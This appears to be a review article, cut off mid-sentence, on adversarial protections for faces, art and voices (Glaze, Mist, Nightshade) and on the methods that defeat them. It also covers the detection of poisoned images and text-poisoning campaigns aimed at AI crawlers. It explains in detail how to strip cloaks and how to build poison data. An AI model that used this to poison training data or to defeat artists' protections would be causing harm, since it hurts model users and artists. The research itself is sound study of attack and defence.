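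*Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloak called ARFP. A network generates the cloak from the picture and a secret 256-bit key, which the user can later use to remove it. The team trained this network against a second one that tried to restore the original face, then tested the cloak against three restoration methods. After restoration with BINN, ARFP still prevented recognition of 91.2% of pictures, compared with 22.0% for Chameleon, an earlier cloak, and 10.1% for Fawkes. After restoration with CycleGAN, ARFP still protected 86.5% of pictures.

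The key helped ARFP resist restoration but was not enough alone. Protection after BINN fell to 41.2% without the key, and to 24.5% with the key but without training against a restorer. More importantly, restoring a picture is a different task from learning to recognise a cloaked one. A trainer with a copy of the tool could generate thousands of keys, cloak a public dataset with them and train an extractor on the results, as in the 2021 study. Zhang and colleagues assume the trainer cannot see the tool's internal parameters, and say their theory gives no formal guarantee.

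The 2021 study has limits too. It used tidy collections of celebrity pictures and let only one person cloak at a time, which may have made the trainer's task easier. But it also favoured the protector by counting only the nearest match and by using pictures that were already cropped and aligned, so the cloaks did not have to survive an unknown preparation step.

### Cloaks of 2025 and 2026

That preparation step matters a great deal. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined how the developers of thirteen face cloaks from 2021 to 2026 had tested them. Only the developers of one cloak, from 2021, had aligned the faces as deployed systems do. Most of the others shrank the whole photograph, or a box around the face, to the network's input size.

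For a standard way of computing perturbations, the share of protected pictures that no longer matched their owner fell from 54.8% to 24.4% when the team sent the same pictures through a realistic system. That system samples the picture at different points, which disturbs a pattern computed for one pixel grid. A trainer would get this advantage without knowing that cloaks exist. For another method, which concentrates the changes on the face, the share fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%.

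Protectors can fix much of this problem by including alignment when they compute the cloak. Doing so raised the standard method's score from 24.4% to 74.6% in the realistic system. LowKey had included alignment in 2021, but later developers dropped it.

Parlayıcı and colleagues also criticise the similarity thresholds used to decide whether two faces match. Developers have copied the same four values from paper to paper since 2021. These thresholds should accept 1% of pairs of strangers as matches, but on whole photographs they accept 2.3% to 5.4%, which makes impersonating another person look easier than it is. With corrected thresholds, one published method's impersonation success rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1%.

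Some newer tools are easier to use. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) presents FaceCloak, which needs one photograph of the user. It generates eight artificial pictures of the same person and computes one cloak that the user can add to any later photograph. In tests that searched a gallery of uncloaked pictures for a match to a cloaked one, the nearest match was wrong 81% to 88% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and surrogate model. *AuraMask* (2026) makes cloaks that look like photo filters and compares them with Fawkes and LowKey on existing recognition models.

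Most adaptive tests of these tools involve editing the pictures. Yahn and colleagues tried noise, blur, JPEG compression and changes to brightness and contrast. *AEGIS* (2025), which presents a cloak for three-dimensional face avatars, tested 49 kinds of processing, including purification by neural networks. On average, 0.44% of the processed pictures matched the person. With a less visible version of the cloak, 4.83% matched on average, and 15.0% matched after a full sequence of purification steps. These editing tests are demanding, but none uses a recognition model trained to recognize cloaked faces.

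Many cloaks move all of a person's pictures to the same wrong place in a model's feature space, so a search with one cloaked picture finds the others. Protego counters this by spreading the cloaked pictures apart. Wang and colleagues measured the share of a person's gallery pictures that such a search returned. The share was 71.68% with no cloaks. A version of Protego that did not spread the pictures apart was worse than no protection, at 78.52%, while the finished tool reduced the share to 18.09%. On MagFace, the share fell from 98% to 34%.

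Blurring, compressing and resizing the pictures hardly changed Protego's results. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning a recognition model on cloaked faces might weaken the protection, but consider this impractical because somebody would have to label the faces by hand. The trainer in the 2021 study avoided that work by running a public cloaking tool on celebrity pictures that were already labeled. Protego's code is also public, so a trainer could do the same with it. Once the trainer has computed a cloak for each celebrity, applying it takes 93 milliseconds per picture.

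## Do Glaze and similar tools stop style copying?

Style cloaks did well in their developers' own tests. In tests of Glaze, the best-known tool, professional artists judged that most copies made from protected pictures failed to imitate the artist's style. Other researchers later got around Glaze and two similar tools by adding random noise to the pictures and running them through a freely available upscaling model. Glaze's developers accept that it is not a permanent solution. They and their critics mainly disagree about whether artists are better off using it.

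### How a model learns a style

Most people who copy styles use Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. It is a *latent diffusion model*. Its *encoder* compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers called a latent, for example from 786,432 values to 16,384. A *denoiser* works on latents, and a *decoder* turns a latent back into a picture.

To train the denoiser, developers take the latent z of a captioned picture and mix it with random noise ε:

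z_t = √a_t · z + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The setting a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number t rises. At a_t = 0.64, for example, the mixture is 0.8 times the latent plus 0.6 times the noise. The denoiser receives the mixture, the step number and the caption c, and has to estimate the noise. Its loss is the average squared error:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and a prompt. It repeatedly estimates the noise and removes a little of it until a clean latent remains, which the decoder turns into a picture.

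To copy a style, the trainer collects an artist's pictures, captions each one with its subject and the artist's name, and continues training the denoiser with the same loss. The model gradually connects the name with whatever the pictures have in common, which is mostly their style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card can be enough. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) copied styles from a single artwork.

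Trainers also use two variants of this method. DreamBooth ties the pictures to a rare word and trains on ordinary pictures of the same kind of subject, so that the model doesn't forget what those look like. *Textual inversion* leaves the model unchanged and only searches for the numbers that represent a new word. These methods usually leave the encoder unchanged, so a protector who can mislead a public encoder usually doesn't have to account for changes to it during training.

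### Glaze's three steps

The same laboratory built Glaze and Fawkes, but Fawkes's method did not work for art. A face recognition model's embedding mainly describes identity, whereas an image generator's encoder has to keep everything needed to redraw the picture, including objects, positions and colours. A cloak that shifts all of this at once uses up its perturbation budget on features unrelated to style.

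Glaze gets around this by comparing two versions of the same picture:

1. It chooses a target style T that differs from the artist's own. It measures how far each candidate style is from the artist's pictures in the encoder's output, keeps those between the 50th and 75th percentile of distance, and picks one at random.
2. It uses an image generator to redraw each picture x in the target style while keeping the subject. The result is Ω(x, T).
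3. It computes a cloak δ that makes the original look like the redrawn version to the encoder Φ:

min over δ of ‖Φ(Ω(x, T)) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

The second term penalises visible changes above a budget p, using the same measure as LowKey.

Suppose the encoder described a picture with only two numbers, one for subject and one for style, and put the original at (5, 1) and the redrawn version at (5, 9). A cloak that can move the picture by 2 units would move it to (5, 3), changing only the style. If the target were an unrelated picture at (13, 9), the same cloak would change the style by only about 1.4 units, because it would change the subject by the same amount. Real encoders don't separate subject and style this neatly, but aiming at the redrawn picture still moves the original in roughly the right direction.

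Shan and colleagues expected Glaze to withstand the retraining that had defeated Fawkes. An image generator's output varies continuously, so even a weakened perturbation can mix some of the wrong style into the copy, whereas a face recognition system outputs a name, which a weakened perturbation may not change.

### Attacking the encoder or the denoiser

Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, also mislead the encoder, but they use one fixed target for every artwork, a dense pattern made of the word "MIST". The tool's default mode adds a second term that raises the denoiser's loss:

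max over δ of w · L(x + δ) − ‖E(y) − E(x + δ)‖

E is the encoder, y is the target pattern and w is a weight. The denoiser term comes from *Adversarial Example Does Good* (2023), which introduced the idea of making a picture look unlike anything the model would generate. Mist's budget is 17/255, about twice the usual budget for unlearnable examples.

*Anti-DreamBooth* (Van Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) works on the denoiser alone. It was built to stop people from generating fake pictures of a particular person, but it also disrupts style copying. The trainer's denoiser changes as it learns from the protected pictures, so the method updates its surrogate as well. It fine-tunes a copy of the surrogate on clean pictures, uses that copy to find perturbations that raise the loss, fine-tunes the surrogate itself on the perturbed pictures, and repeats. The alternation resembles the one for error-minimising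 noise, except that the perturbations raise the loss instead of lowering it.

The encoder is probably a better target for perturbations than the denoiser. *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023) found that perturbations mainly affect the encoder and that the denoiser resists them. In Liang and Wu's tests, attacking the denoiser alone worked best against textual inversion, which leaves the denoiser unchanged, but attacking the encoder worked better against DreamBooth, which retrains the denoiser.

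Liang and Wu also found in their own tests that cropping and enlarging a protected image can weaken its cloak. They measured precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble the originals. With DreamBooth, precision was 88% for unprotected Van Gogh paintings and 10% for paintings protected with Mist's default mode. It rose to 72% when they cut 64 pixels off each side of the protected paintings and enlarged them again.

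### How artists rated the copies

Shan and colleagues asked artists to judge Glaze because style has no agreed mathematical definition. Each participant saw four original pictures by an artist alongside four copies, and rated the protection's success on a five-point scale. The artists copied were four living professionals, who supplied private work, and nine historical painters. At least ten participants rated each copying attempt.

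With Stable Diffusion and the standard perturbation budget of p = 0.05, raters judged the protection successful or very successful 94.3% of the time for living artists and 93.3% for historical ones. Without Glaze, the figures were below 5%. Glaze was nearly as successful, at about 92%, against a commercial style-copying service whose model its developers did not know. When only a quarter of an artist's pictures were cloaked, the figure was 87.2%.

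The cloak visibly alters the picture. More than 92% of the 1,156 artists who compared cloaked pictures with the originals were willing to post the cloaked versions at the standard perturbation budget. Almost a third would have accepted a budget four times as large, which leaves obvious marks. Some artists explained that they already posted low-resolution or watermarked pictures.

The team also tried to defeat its own tool. Adding random noise to the pictures before training, or compressing them with JPEG, left the tool's success rate above 87%. When the team also cleaned up the finished copies, the rate fell to 85.3% at worst. Retraining the encoder on cloaked art, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had done for faces, left the rate above 88%.

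Many of these countermeasures failed because a model trained on noisy pictures learns to produce noisy pictures, and artists counted a bad-looking copy as a success for Glaze. These failures did not show what would happen if a trainer removed the noise properly before training.

### The dispute over IMPRESS

*IMPRESS* (2023) proposed a way to clean protected pictures first. It uses a side effect of cloaks that target the encoder. If an ordinary picture goes through the encoder and the decoder, it comes out looking much the same. A cloaked picture comes out looking noticeably different, because its latent describes something else. IMPRESS makes further small changes to the cloaked picture until it survives the round trip:

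min over δ of ‖(x + δ) − D(E(x + δ))‖²

Here x is the cloaked picture, D is the decoder, and a limit on visible change keeps the result close to x. The researchers also tried adding this measure to existing protections, so that a cloaked picture would pass the test from the start, but they found it hard to make effective cloaks this way.

Within months, the Glaze team replied in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They objected that the IMPRESS experiments had focused on painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles Stable Diffusion had already learned. In their own tests on two living artists, copies made from cleaned pictures had many flaws. They also found that IMPRESS did badly on smooth styles such as realism, and that it blurred uncloaked pictures.

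They also objected to the automatic scoring, which used CLIP to check whether copies belonged to the right genre, because even a very poor cubist painting counts as cubism. The objection is sound, though the original Glaze evaluation had used a similar score alongside its artists' ratings. The reply relied on example pictures and included no ratings, so it didn't settle how well IMPRESS worked.

### A user study of three tools

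In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tried to answer these objections. They chose five historical artists and five contemporary ones whose work was unlikely to appear much in Stable Diffusion 2.1's training data. They protected 18 pictures by each artist with Glaze 1.1.1, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth, at settings meant to give the strongest protection, and assumed that the trainer had no unprotected pictures. They then fine-tuned the model with a standard public script and generated pictures for ten prompts per artist.

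For each tool, they tried ordinary fine-tuning and four countermeasures:

- *Gaussian noising* adds a small amount of random noise before training.
- *DiffPure* adds noise and lets another diffusion model, Stable Diffusion XL, remove it.
- *Noisy upscaling* adds noise and then runs the picture through Stable Diffusion's upscaler, a model that enlarges pictures and fills in detail.
- *IMPRESS++* extends IMPRESS with a different loss and further cleaning.

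Noisy upscaling differs only slightly from methods that the Glaze team had tried. Compressing a picture with JPEG before upscaling it works poorly, because the upscaler magnifies the compression artifacts. Adding random noise instead works better, because the upscaler was trained on pictures with that kind of noise and removes much of the cloak along with it.

People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, compared pairs of pictures. One came from a model trained on protected art and the other from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected art. Five people judged each pair for quality, and five for style. For each question and artist, the success rate is

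(number of judgments that prefer the copy from protected art) ÷ (10 prompts × 5 people)

If the protection has no effect, people have no reason to prefer either picture, and the rate should be about 50%. Perfect protection would give a rate near zero. Hönig and colleagues averaged the results of the two questions, which were similar.

With noisy upscaling, the median success rate across artists was above 40% for all three tools. The method worked about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so the objection that weakened IMPRESS doesn't apply. When the best of the four countermeasures was chosen for each picture, people preferred the resulting copies to those made from unprotected art. That comparison favours the trainer because it sets the best of four attempts against a single attempt on unprotected art, but a real trainer could also keep the best of several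 attempts.

Glaze did poorly even when the trainer made no attempt to get around it. With ordinary fine-tuning, people preferred the copy made from protected art over the copy made from unprotected art about 30% of the time, whereas the original evaluation implied at most 10%. In that evaluation, copying succeeded in 6% of cases with protected art and failed in 4% with unprotected art. Someone would prefer the copy from protected art only if it had succeeded or the other had failed, which could happen in at most 6% + 4% = 10% of cases.

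Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to the fine-tuning script. Theirs used a different software library and different settings from the Glaze team's, and was not chosen to defeat Glaze. Artists can't control which script someone uses to copy their style. Part of the difference could also come from the judges, since artists judged the copies for the 10% figure and online workers did so for the 30% figure. People who can't tell good copies from bad ones, or who answer carelessly, push the rate towards 50%, which makes any protection look weaker. The researchers screened out poor answers, but they could not recruit enough artists for a comparison. Most of those they approached were reluctant to take part in a study of the tools' limits.

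The rates also varied widely between artists. Noisy upscaling did worst for artists whose style the model could barely copy even from unprotected art. In many of the clearest failures, training on the cleaned pictures produced images without visible traces of the cloak, but neither those images nor the ones produced by training on unprotected art matched the artist's style.

### Glaze's answer and the difference between artworks

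The Glaze team confirmed that noisy upscaling significantly weakened version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0, but Hönig and colleagues had found that version 2.0 did not protect against their methods. The Glaze team then released version 2.1 with changes to resist the upscaler. Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* page now offers version 2.2, which adds support for newer graphics cards.

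The team also argued that noisy upscaling destroys part of what the trainer wants. It compared the method to firing many small pellets at a picture and letting a model fill in the holes. Removing more of the cloak also replaces more of the artist's own detail with detail the model makes up. Faces and textured art lose the most detail, while flat colours and smooth surfaces lose little.

This argument is plausible and explains some of the variation between artists. But according to the team's own accounts, IMPRESS does badly on smooth art and noisy upscaling does badly on textured art. A trainer can choose the method that suits the picture, so artists have less protection than the argument may suggest.

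In November 2026, Kang and colleagues measured how much protection varied between artworks, using 300 artworks and six protection methods that did not include Glaze. For each artwork, they compared a model fine-tuned on the protected version with one fine-tuned on the original. Protection varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between repeated runs on the same artwork. Artworks that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others.

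They counted an artwork as protected if its score passed the threshold at which raters found about half of the generated pictures unusable, either because the style was gone or because the picture was too distorted. After noisy upscaling, the best single method at its highest strength, 18/255, protected 47% to 55% of the artworks, depending on how they measured style and quality. This standard is lenient, since a copier who finds half of the pictures unusable can generate twice as many.

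Their tool, PATINA, makes a short trial cloak, predicts how well each method would protect the artwork, and picks the weakest one that should be enough. It takes about 28% of the computing of one fine-tuning run. If no method looks strong enough, PATINA warns the artist before the picture goes online. When the team set noisy upscaling as the expected cleaning method, PATINA flagged 40% to 57% of the artworks. By one measure of style, 33% of the flagged artworks passed the test at full strength, compared with 74% of the others. But the artist has to guess which cleaning method a trainer will use, and PATINA can't predict the effect of one that doesn't exist yet.

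### Asking an image editor to remove the cloak

By 2026, trainers no longer needed a special method to remove these protections. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to general image-editing models with short instructions such as "Denoise the image". They used OpenAI's GPT-4o image model and four open models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, without adapting any of them to a particular protection.

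The study covers six protections in eight cases, three of which concern Mist. The table shows one main result for each protection.

| Protection and purpose | Measure | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable, against face manipulation | Reconstructed faces that match the person | 0% | 77.8% |
| Mist, against style copying | Copies with Van Gogh's style among CLIP's three best guesses | 1.3% | 74.6% |
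| SIREN, to trace training on a picture | Generated pictures traced | 100% | 1.6% |
| PRC, a watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 25.8% |
| Tree-Ring, a watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 68.1% |
| VINE, a watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 87.8% |

The editing models removed most of the protection in four cases in the table but only weakened the last two watermarks. VINE survived best because it places its pattern in the coarse structure of the picture, which editing models tend to preserve. However, most of the pattern lies near the picture's edges, and cropping off 0.7% of the picture reduced detection to 6.6%. Larger and newer editing models were generally better at removing protection than older ones, so pictures already online may become less protected as models improve.

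The Van Gogh result is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. It comes from 19 paintings by an artist whose style the model had already learned, and it uses the kind of CLIP score that the Glaze team had criticised. CLIP ranked Van Gogh first for only 4.1% of the copies. FLUX still did better than INSIGHT, a method designed to remove this kind of protection. CLIP ranked Van Gogh in the top three for 48.2% of INSIGHT's copies and first for 0.7%.

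Pleimling and colleagues also ran a user study on Mist, using pictures of cats instead of an artist's work. They took 100 pictures in groups of five, protected and cleaned them, and used textual inversion to generate new ones. Fifteen people compared the results with pictures generated from unprotected originals. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided.

In more than 80% of comparisons, participants found pictures made from images GPT-4o had cleaned more fitting than pictures made from the unprotected originals. A second study with six people compared GPT-4o with noisy upscaling and with LightShed, a cleaner trained on pairs of protected and unprotected pictures. GPT-4o did better in 87% to 100% of comparisons on how well the picture fitted its subject.

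These results show that an editing model can produce clean, attractive training pictures, but provide little evidence about whether the pictures keep an artist's style. A copy that looks better than one made from the unprotected original may get some of its qualities from the editing model, which matters when copying an artist's style but not when generating cats. The study also found no significant difference between pictures generated from unprotected originals and those generated from uncleaned Mist-protected ones. Either Mist had little effect in this test or there were too few participants to detect it.

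*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) tested textual inversion with artworks by three artists and found that its editing-based cleaner, EditorClean, neutralised protections against both style copying and DreamBooth. The protections tested again included Mist.

Protectors could try to account for the editing model when computing the cloak, so that the cloak survives editing. Pleimling and colleagues tried this with UnGANable on 17 pictures whose protection they had already removed. After each round of changes, they ran the picture through Stable Diffusion XL and continued from the result. The protection stopped improving after four rounds, and cleaning still succeeded on 83% of the pictures. With a similar version of SIREN, cleaning reduced the share of traced pictures from 99% to zero. Pleimling and colleagues did not try to adapt Mist to survive cleaning and did not test Glaze, so a style cloak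 that survives an editing model may still be possible.

### Cloaks for voices

Voice-cloning programs can imitate a speaker from a few seconds of audio, and tools such as AntiFake add faint noise to recordings so that the imitation sounds like somebody else. In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested AntiFake and two similar tools against six cloning programs, using recordings of 25 speakers. When AntiFake protected the recordings, one speaker-verification system accepted only 16.4% of the cloned voices as the real person. Cleaning the recordings first with an existing tool raised this to 45.1%, and the team's own method raised it to 76.2%. That method adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, then restores detail using the sequence of speech sounds, because the protection disturbs the words much less than the speaker's voice. The team also computed new noise for one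 of the other tools with full access to the cleaning method, and the system still accepted more than 80% of the cloned voices after cleaning. The cloning programs needed no further training, so cleaning the recording was the copier's only extra work.

### Is imperfect protection better than none?

The Glaze team compares its tool to spam filters, virus scanners and firewalls, which are useful even though none stops everything. It argues that people copy artists' styles every day and that artists know they will have to update their protection. The team says on its page explaining Glaze that it is "not a permanent solution against AI mimicry", and it keeps the code private to make the tool harder to defeat.

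Hönig and colleagues reply that weak protection can leave artists worse off than no tool at all, because those who trust it may publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. They also point out that cloaks make the published art look worse.

The two sides are partly talking about different artists. Let g be what an artist gains from posting, H the expected harm from copying if the pictures have no cloak, r the share of that harm that remains with a cloak, and c the cost of using it. Compared with having no tool,

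an artist who would post anyway gains (1 − r) · H − c

an artist who posts only because of the tool gains g − r · H − c

With invented values of g = 10, H = 30 and c = 1, a cloak that prevents 90% of the harm gains the first artist 26 and the second 6. If it prevents only 20%, the first artist still gains 5, but the second loses 15. The spam-filter argument therefore applies to the first artist, and the critics' warning to the second.

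Both kinds of artist probably exist. In the survey by Shan and colleagues, over 95% of the artists posted work online, and 53% of those expected to post less or remove work because of AI copying. More than half of that group thought this would significantly harm their careers, so g is large for them too. But the survey measured intentions, so it doesn't show how many artists changed their minds because of Glaze.

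The comparison with spam filters is also imperfect, because an updated filter protects future email, but an updated style cloak, like an updated face cloak, doesn't protect pictures that a trainer has already saved. This matters less for artists whose style changes. More than 81% of the artists surveyed said their style had changed over their careers, and half of that group were less worried about people copying their old work.

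A cloak might be useful even if anyone can remove it. Shan, Wu and colleagues suggested that it could count as an explicit refusal to allow training, and that removing it might break a US law against bypassing technical protections for copyrighted work, though they presented this as an open legal question.

The most useful missing number is how many copiers clean the pictures before training on them. Cleaning is easy, but someone who has never heard of Glaze may not think to do it. Researchers could look at websites where people share fine-tuned models and compare models that imitate artists who cloak their work with models that imitate similar artists who don't. If most copiers don't clean the pictures, and the models imitating cloaked artists are clearly worse, Glaze prevents real harm despite the laboratory results. The 30% success rate without any countermeasure suggests that the benefit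 would be smaller than in the original evaluation.

Researchers could test the critics' warning by offering the tool to a random half of a group of artists who are holding work back, then recording how much each half publishes, how safe they think their work is, and how often copies appear. If the artists with the tool publish much more and overestimate its strength, the warning is justified. If they publish about as much as the others, or understand the risk and still choose to post, the warning is much weaker.

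Settling the argument about lost detail would take a blind comparison of copies made from cleaned pictures with copies made from unprotected ones, with the copied artists among the judges. It should use the current version of Glaze, the newest editing models and both textured and flat art. Hönig and colleagues ran blind comparisons but did not include enough artists, and the Glaze team responded with selected examples. If the artists consistently prefer the copies from unprotected art, removing the cloak makes the copies worse in a way that online workers fail to notice. Customers might not notice it either, and their choices affect an artist's income.

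## Can poisoned data deter unauthorised training?

Poisoned pictures can damage an image generator that trains on them. In laboratory tests, about a hundred were enough to corrupt what a model draws for one word. But they are probably a weak deterrent, because trainers can now detect almost all pictures poisoned with the best-known tool, and checking for them seems to require few resources. For text, the strongest evidence concerns hidden triggers, which leave a model's ordinary behaviour intact.

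Poisoning is meant to damage a model, while Glaze is meant to protect an artist's own style from being copied. An artist who publishes poisoned pictures accepts visible changes to them and spends computing time, but benefits only if trainers as a group become more careful, in which case other artists benefit just as much. The damage also affects everyone who uses the model, including people who had no part in collecting the data.

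### How Nightshade works

Nightshade breaks the link between a word and what a picture of it should show. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, first tried the crudest method, which is to publish pictures of cats with captions about dogs. It took 500 to 1,000 such pictures to corrupt a model's idea of a dog, and a program that checks captions against pictures caught 89% of them. Nightshade instead starts from real pictures of dogs with correct captions:

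1. Collect captioned pictures of dogs and rank the captions by how close they are to the word "dog" in a model's text encoder. Pick at random from the top 5,000, so that a trainer cannot repeat the selection.
2. Ask an open image generator for "a photo of a cat" once for each chosen picture.
3. Pair each dog picture with a generated cat and compute a perturbation that makes the two look alike to the surrogate's image encoder.

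The last step uses the same formula as Glaze, but the target is an unrelated object instead of the same picture in another style. The limit on visible changes was 0.07, and each picture took 94 seconds to process on a graphics card. An altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but the trainer's encoder represents it as something close to a cat, and the model learns to connect that representation with the word "dog".

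The generated cats make the poison stronger. Real photographs of dogs differ in pose, lighting and background, so the changes they make to a model's parameters partly cancel out. Generated cats are all typical cats and push the model in the same direction. In the extreme case, 10,000 equal steps in unrelated directions end about √10,000 = 100 steps from the start, as far as 100 steps in a straight line. Real dog pictures have something in common, so the actual advantage is smaller. But when the team used Glaze's perturbations as poison, it needed 800 pictures, about as many as with false captions.

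### When a hundred pictures are enough

Image generators train on hundreds of millions of pictures, but only a small share of these relate to any one concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, the word "dog" appears in about 0.1% of captions and "fantasy" in 0.04%. Shan and colleagues call this *concept sparsity*, and it means that the poison only has to outweigh the clean pictures of one concept.

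Nightshade tested poisoned pictures on four image generators, one trained from scratch on a million pictures and three (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd) updated with 100,000 new pictures each. With 50 poisoned pictures, 70% to 80% of the images generated for the poisoned word showed something else, according to a CLIP classifier. With 200, more than 84% did, compared with less than 8% for clean models. When the protector made the poison using a different model from the trainer's, 200 poisoned pictures still succeeded 72% to 90% of the time.

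Poisoning "dog" also corrupted "puppy" and "husky", so rewording the prompt did not help users much. Unrelated words were almost unaffected. A model poisoned with 500 pictures still failed 84% of the time after further training on 200,000 clean ones.

These small numbers depend on small amounts of competing data. For the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed for 90% success grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures of related things, at about 2% of that number. That model's training data had only 2,260 related pictures for the average concept. LAION-Aesthetic has about 624,000 pictures related to "dragon", so the same rate would require roughly 12,500 poisoned pictures. For "portrait", it would require almost 400,000. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the range of the experiment, but they suggest that a model trained from scratch on a very large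 collection is much harder to poison.

Updating an existing model is riskier for the trainer because the new data is limited. If dogs were as common in the 100,000 new pictures as in LAION-Aesthetic, only about 100 captions mentioned them, so 100 poisoned dog pictures would have made up half of the new data on dogs.

Ruining a whole model took far more poison. Shan and colleagues attacked 250 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 pictures each, using these 25,000 poisoned pictures alongside 100,000 clean ones. A standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, where lower is better, rose from 15.0 to 39.6, compared with 49.4 for a model that outputs random noise. The damage was severe, but artists are unlikely to reach that share of poisoned pictures by accident in a large scrape.

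### Finding the poison

The Nightshade team tested several defences that a trainer might use. Discarding pictures with an unusually high training loss removed 47% of the poisoned pictures and 10% of the clean ones. That left 159 of 300 poisoned pictures, more than enough for the attack to work. Checking captions against pictures also caught only 47% of the poison, because Nightshade's captions match its pictures. Replacing every caption with one written by a captioning model lowered Nightshade's success rate by less than six percentage points.

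A filter works much better if it learns from the tool itself. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, ran pictures through the public protection tools and trained a detector on the results. Because the trainer has both versions of each picture, the exact perturbation is known. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe how the detector works:

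1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then expands it again, learns to output the perturbation δ̂ instead of the picture.
2. The detector computes the *Shannon entropy* of this output, which measures how varied its values are:

H = −Σ pₖ · log₂ pₖ

3. If H exceeds a threshold, it flags the picture and subtracts the estimated perturbation, leaving x − δ̂.

Here pₖ is the share of output values equal to k. A blank output has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over four values has an entropy of 2. An unprotected picture should give a nearly blank output, because it contains no perturbation to reconstruct.

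LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms in the test. At that detection rate, a protector would need about 500,000 poisoned pictures in a scrape for 100 to pass the filter. The true false-alarm rate may not be exactly zero, but even at one per 10,000 clean pictures, the trainer would discard little usable data.

Foerster and colleagues also report that LightShed works against Glaze and several other protections, and that a single trained model can recognise more than one kind of protection. According to Martin and colleagues, LightShed reconstructs perturbations accurately even when people combine tools or moderately edit the protected pictures. But the 99.98% figure is for detecting Nightshade, and removing a perturbation well is harder than detecting it.

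LightShed did badly in the cat-picture study by Pleimling and colleagues, which used the version that LightShed's developers had trained for Mist. In over 85% of comparisons, people preferred pictures generated from unprotected originals to those generated from LightShed's cleaned versions. Mist alone had no clear effect in that study, so the cleaning may have made the pictures worse. One of LightShed's developers co-wrote the study, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the result.

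A trainer may not need to find the poison. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) replaces the image encoder with one that perturbations disturb less. When a diffusion model was fine-tuned on 10,000 pictures with varying amounts of Nightshade poison, the new encoder largely neutralised the poison. Once the encoder is ready, the pictures need no separate cleaning.

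### Why the perturbations stand out

Nightshade's changes are faint but not random. Martin and colleagues examined how the detector LightShed responds to nine pictures, each in four versions: clean, with Glaze, with Nightshade, and with Nightshade followed by Glaze. In LightShed's internal features, versions of the same picture stayed close together, so neither tool made a picture look like something entirely different. Among the versions of each picture, though, the clean and Nightshade ones formed separate clusters.

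A small set of channels in the detector's middle layers responded strongly to protected pictures across different styles of art. A Fourier analysis, which splits a picture into coarse and fine patterns, also showed that the perturbations concentrate along the directions already dominant in the picture rather than spreading out like noise. A network can learn such regularities from examples. Adding Glaze on top of Nightshade made the structure easier to detect, so combining the tools did not help artists hide either one.

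The evidence is suggestive but too narrow to support a general conclusion. It covers only nine pictures, and LightShed had already learned to find these perturbations, so its responses don't show that every detector would find them as easily. One of the tests is also hard to interpret because it mostly maps brightness. It blacked out one patch of the clean picture at a time and measured the difference from the protected picture, but blacking out a bright patch makes a large difference whatever the perturbation is.

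A protector could try to make the perturbations less regular, for example by varying their position and strength. But the perturbations still have to move the encoder's representation of a picture towards a chosen target, which limits how random they can be.

### Poisoned text

Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, tries to get AI companies' web crawlers to collect harmful training data. Futurism cites a source who told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. According to SC Media, the material includes code with subtle logic errors, and supporters describe poisoning as a "weapon" against the unchecked advance of AI. The goal is plainly to damage models. A website that serves this code to crawlers does not hide its own articles, so a trainer can still collect them.

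ShieldFont tries to protect the page that uses it. It became public in July 2026, although Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* dates the project's launch to October 2025. TechSpot explains that most large-scale scrapers copy a page's HTML source, whereas people see what the browser draws. ShieldFont changes some words in the source and uses glyph substitution, a standard font feature, to display the original words. For example, the source might contain "The bridge is closed" while readers see "The bridge is open", so a simple scraper would get only the false sentence.

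A trainer who knows about the font can get around it. The browser needs the font file to display the right words, so the trainer can download the same file and apply the same substitutions. The trainer could also run text recognition on a screenshot, though this would take more computation per page. Screen readers for blind people normally use the source text too, so the site would have to give them a correct version, which a scraper could copy.

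It is unclear whether either project has changed a production model. Outsiders rarely know which pages a company collected, which ones it filtered out, or how the model would have behaved without them. A drop in coding performance after Poison Fountain's launch would prove little without a comparison model trained on the same data without the poison. The number of crawler visits is not evidence of damage either, because a company can discard a page after downloading it.

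### What 250 documents can do

SC Media reports that Poison Fountain draws on research in which small amounts of malicious data impaired a model. In the largest such study, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested something narrower than whether 250 documents can ruin a language model, although the study is often read as showing that they can.

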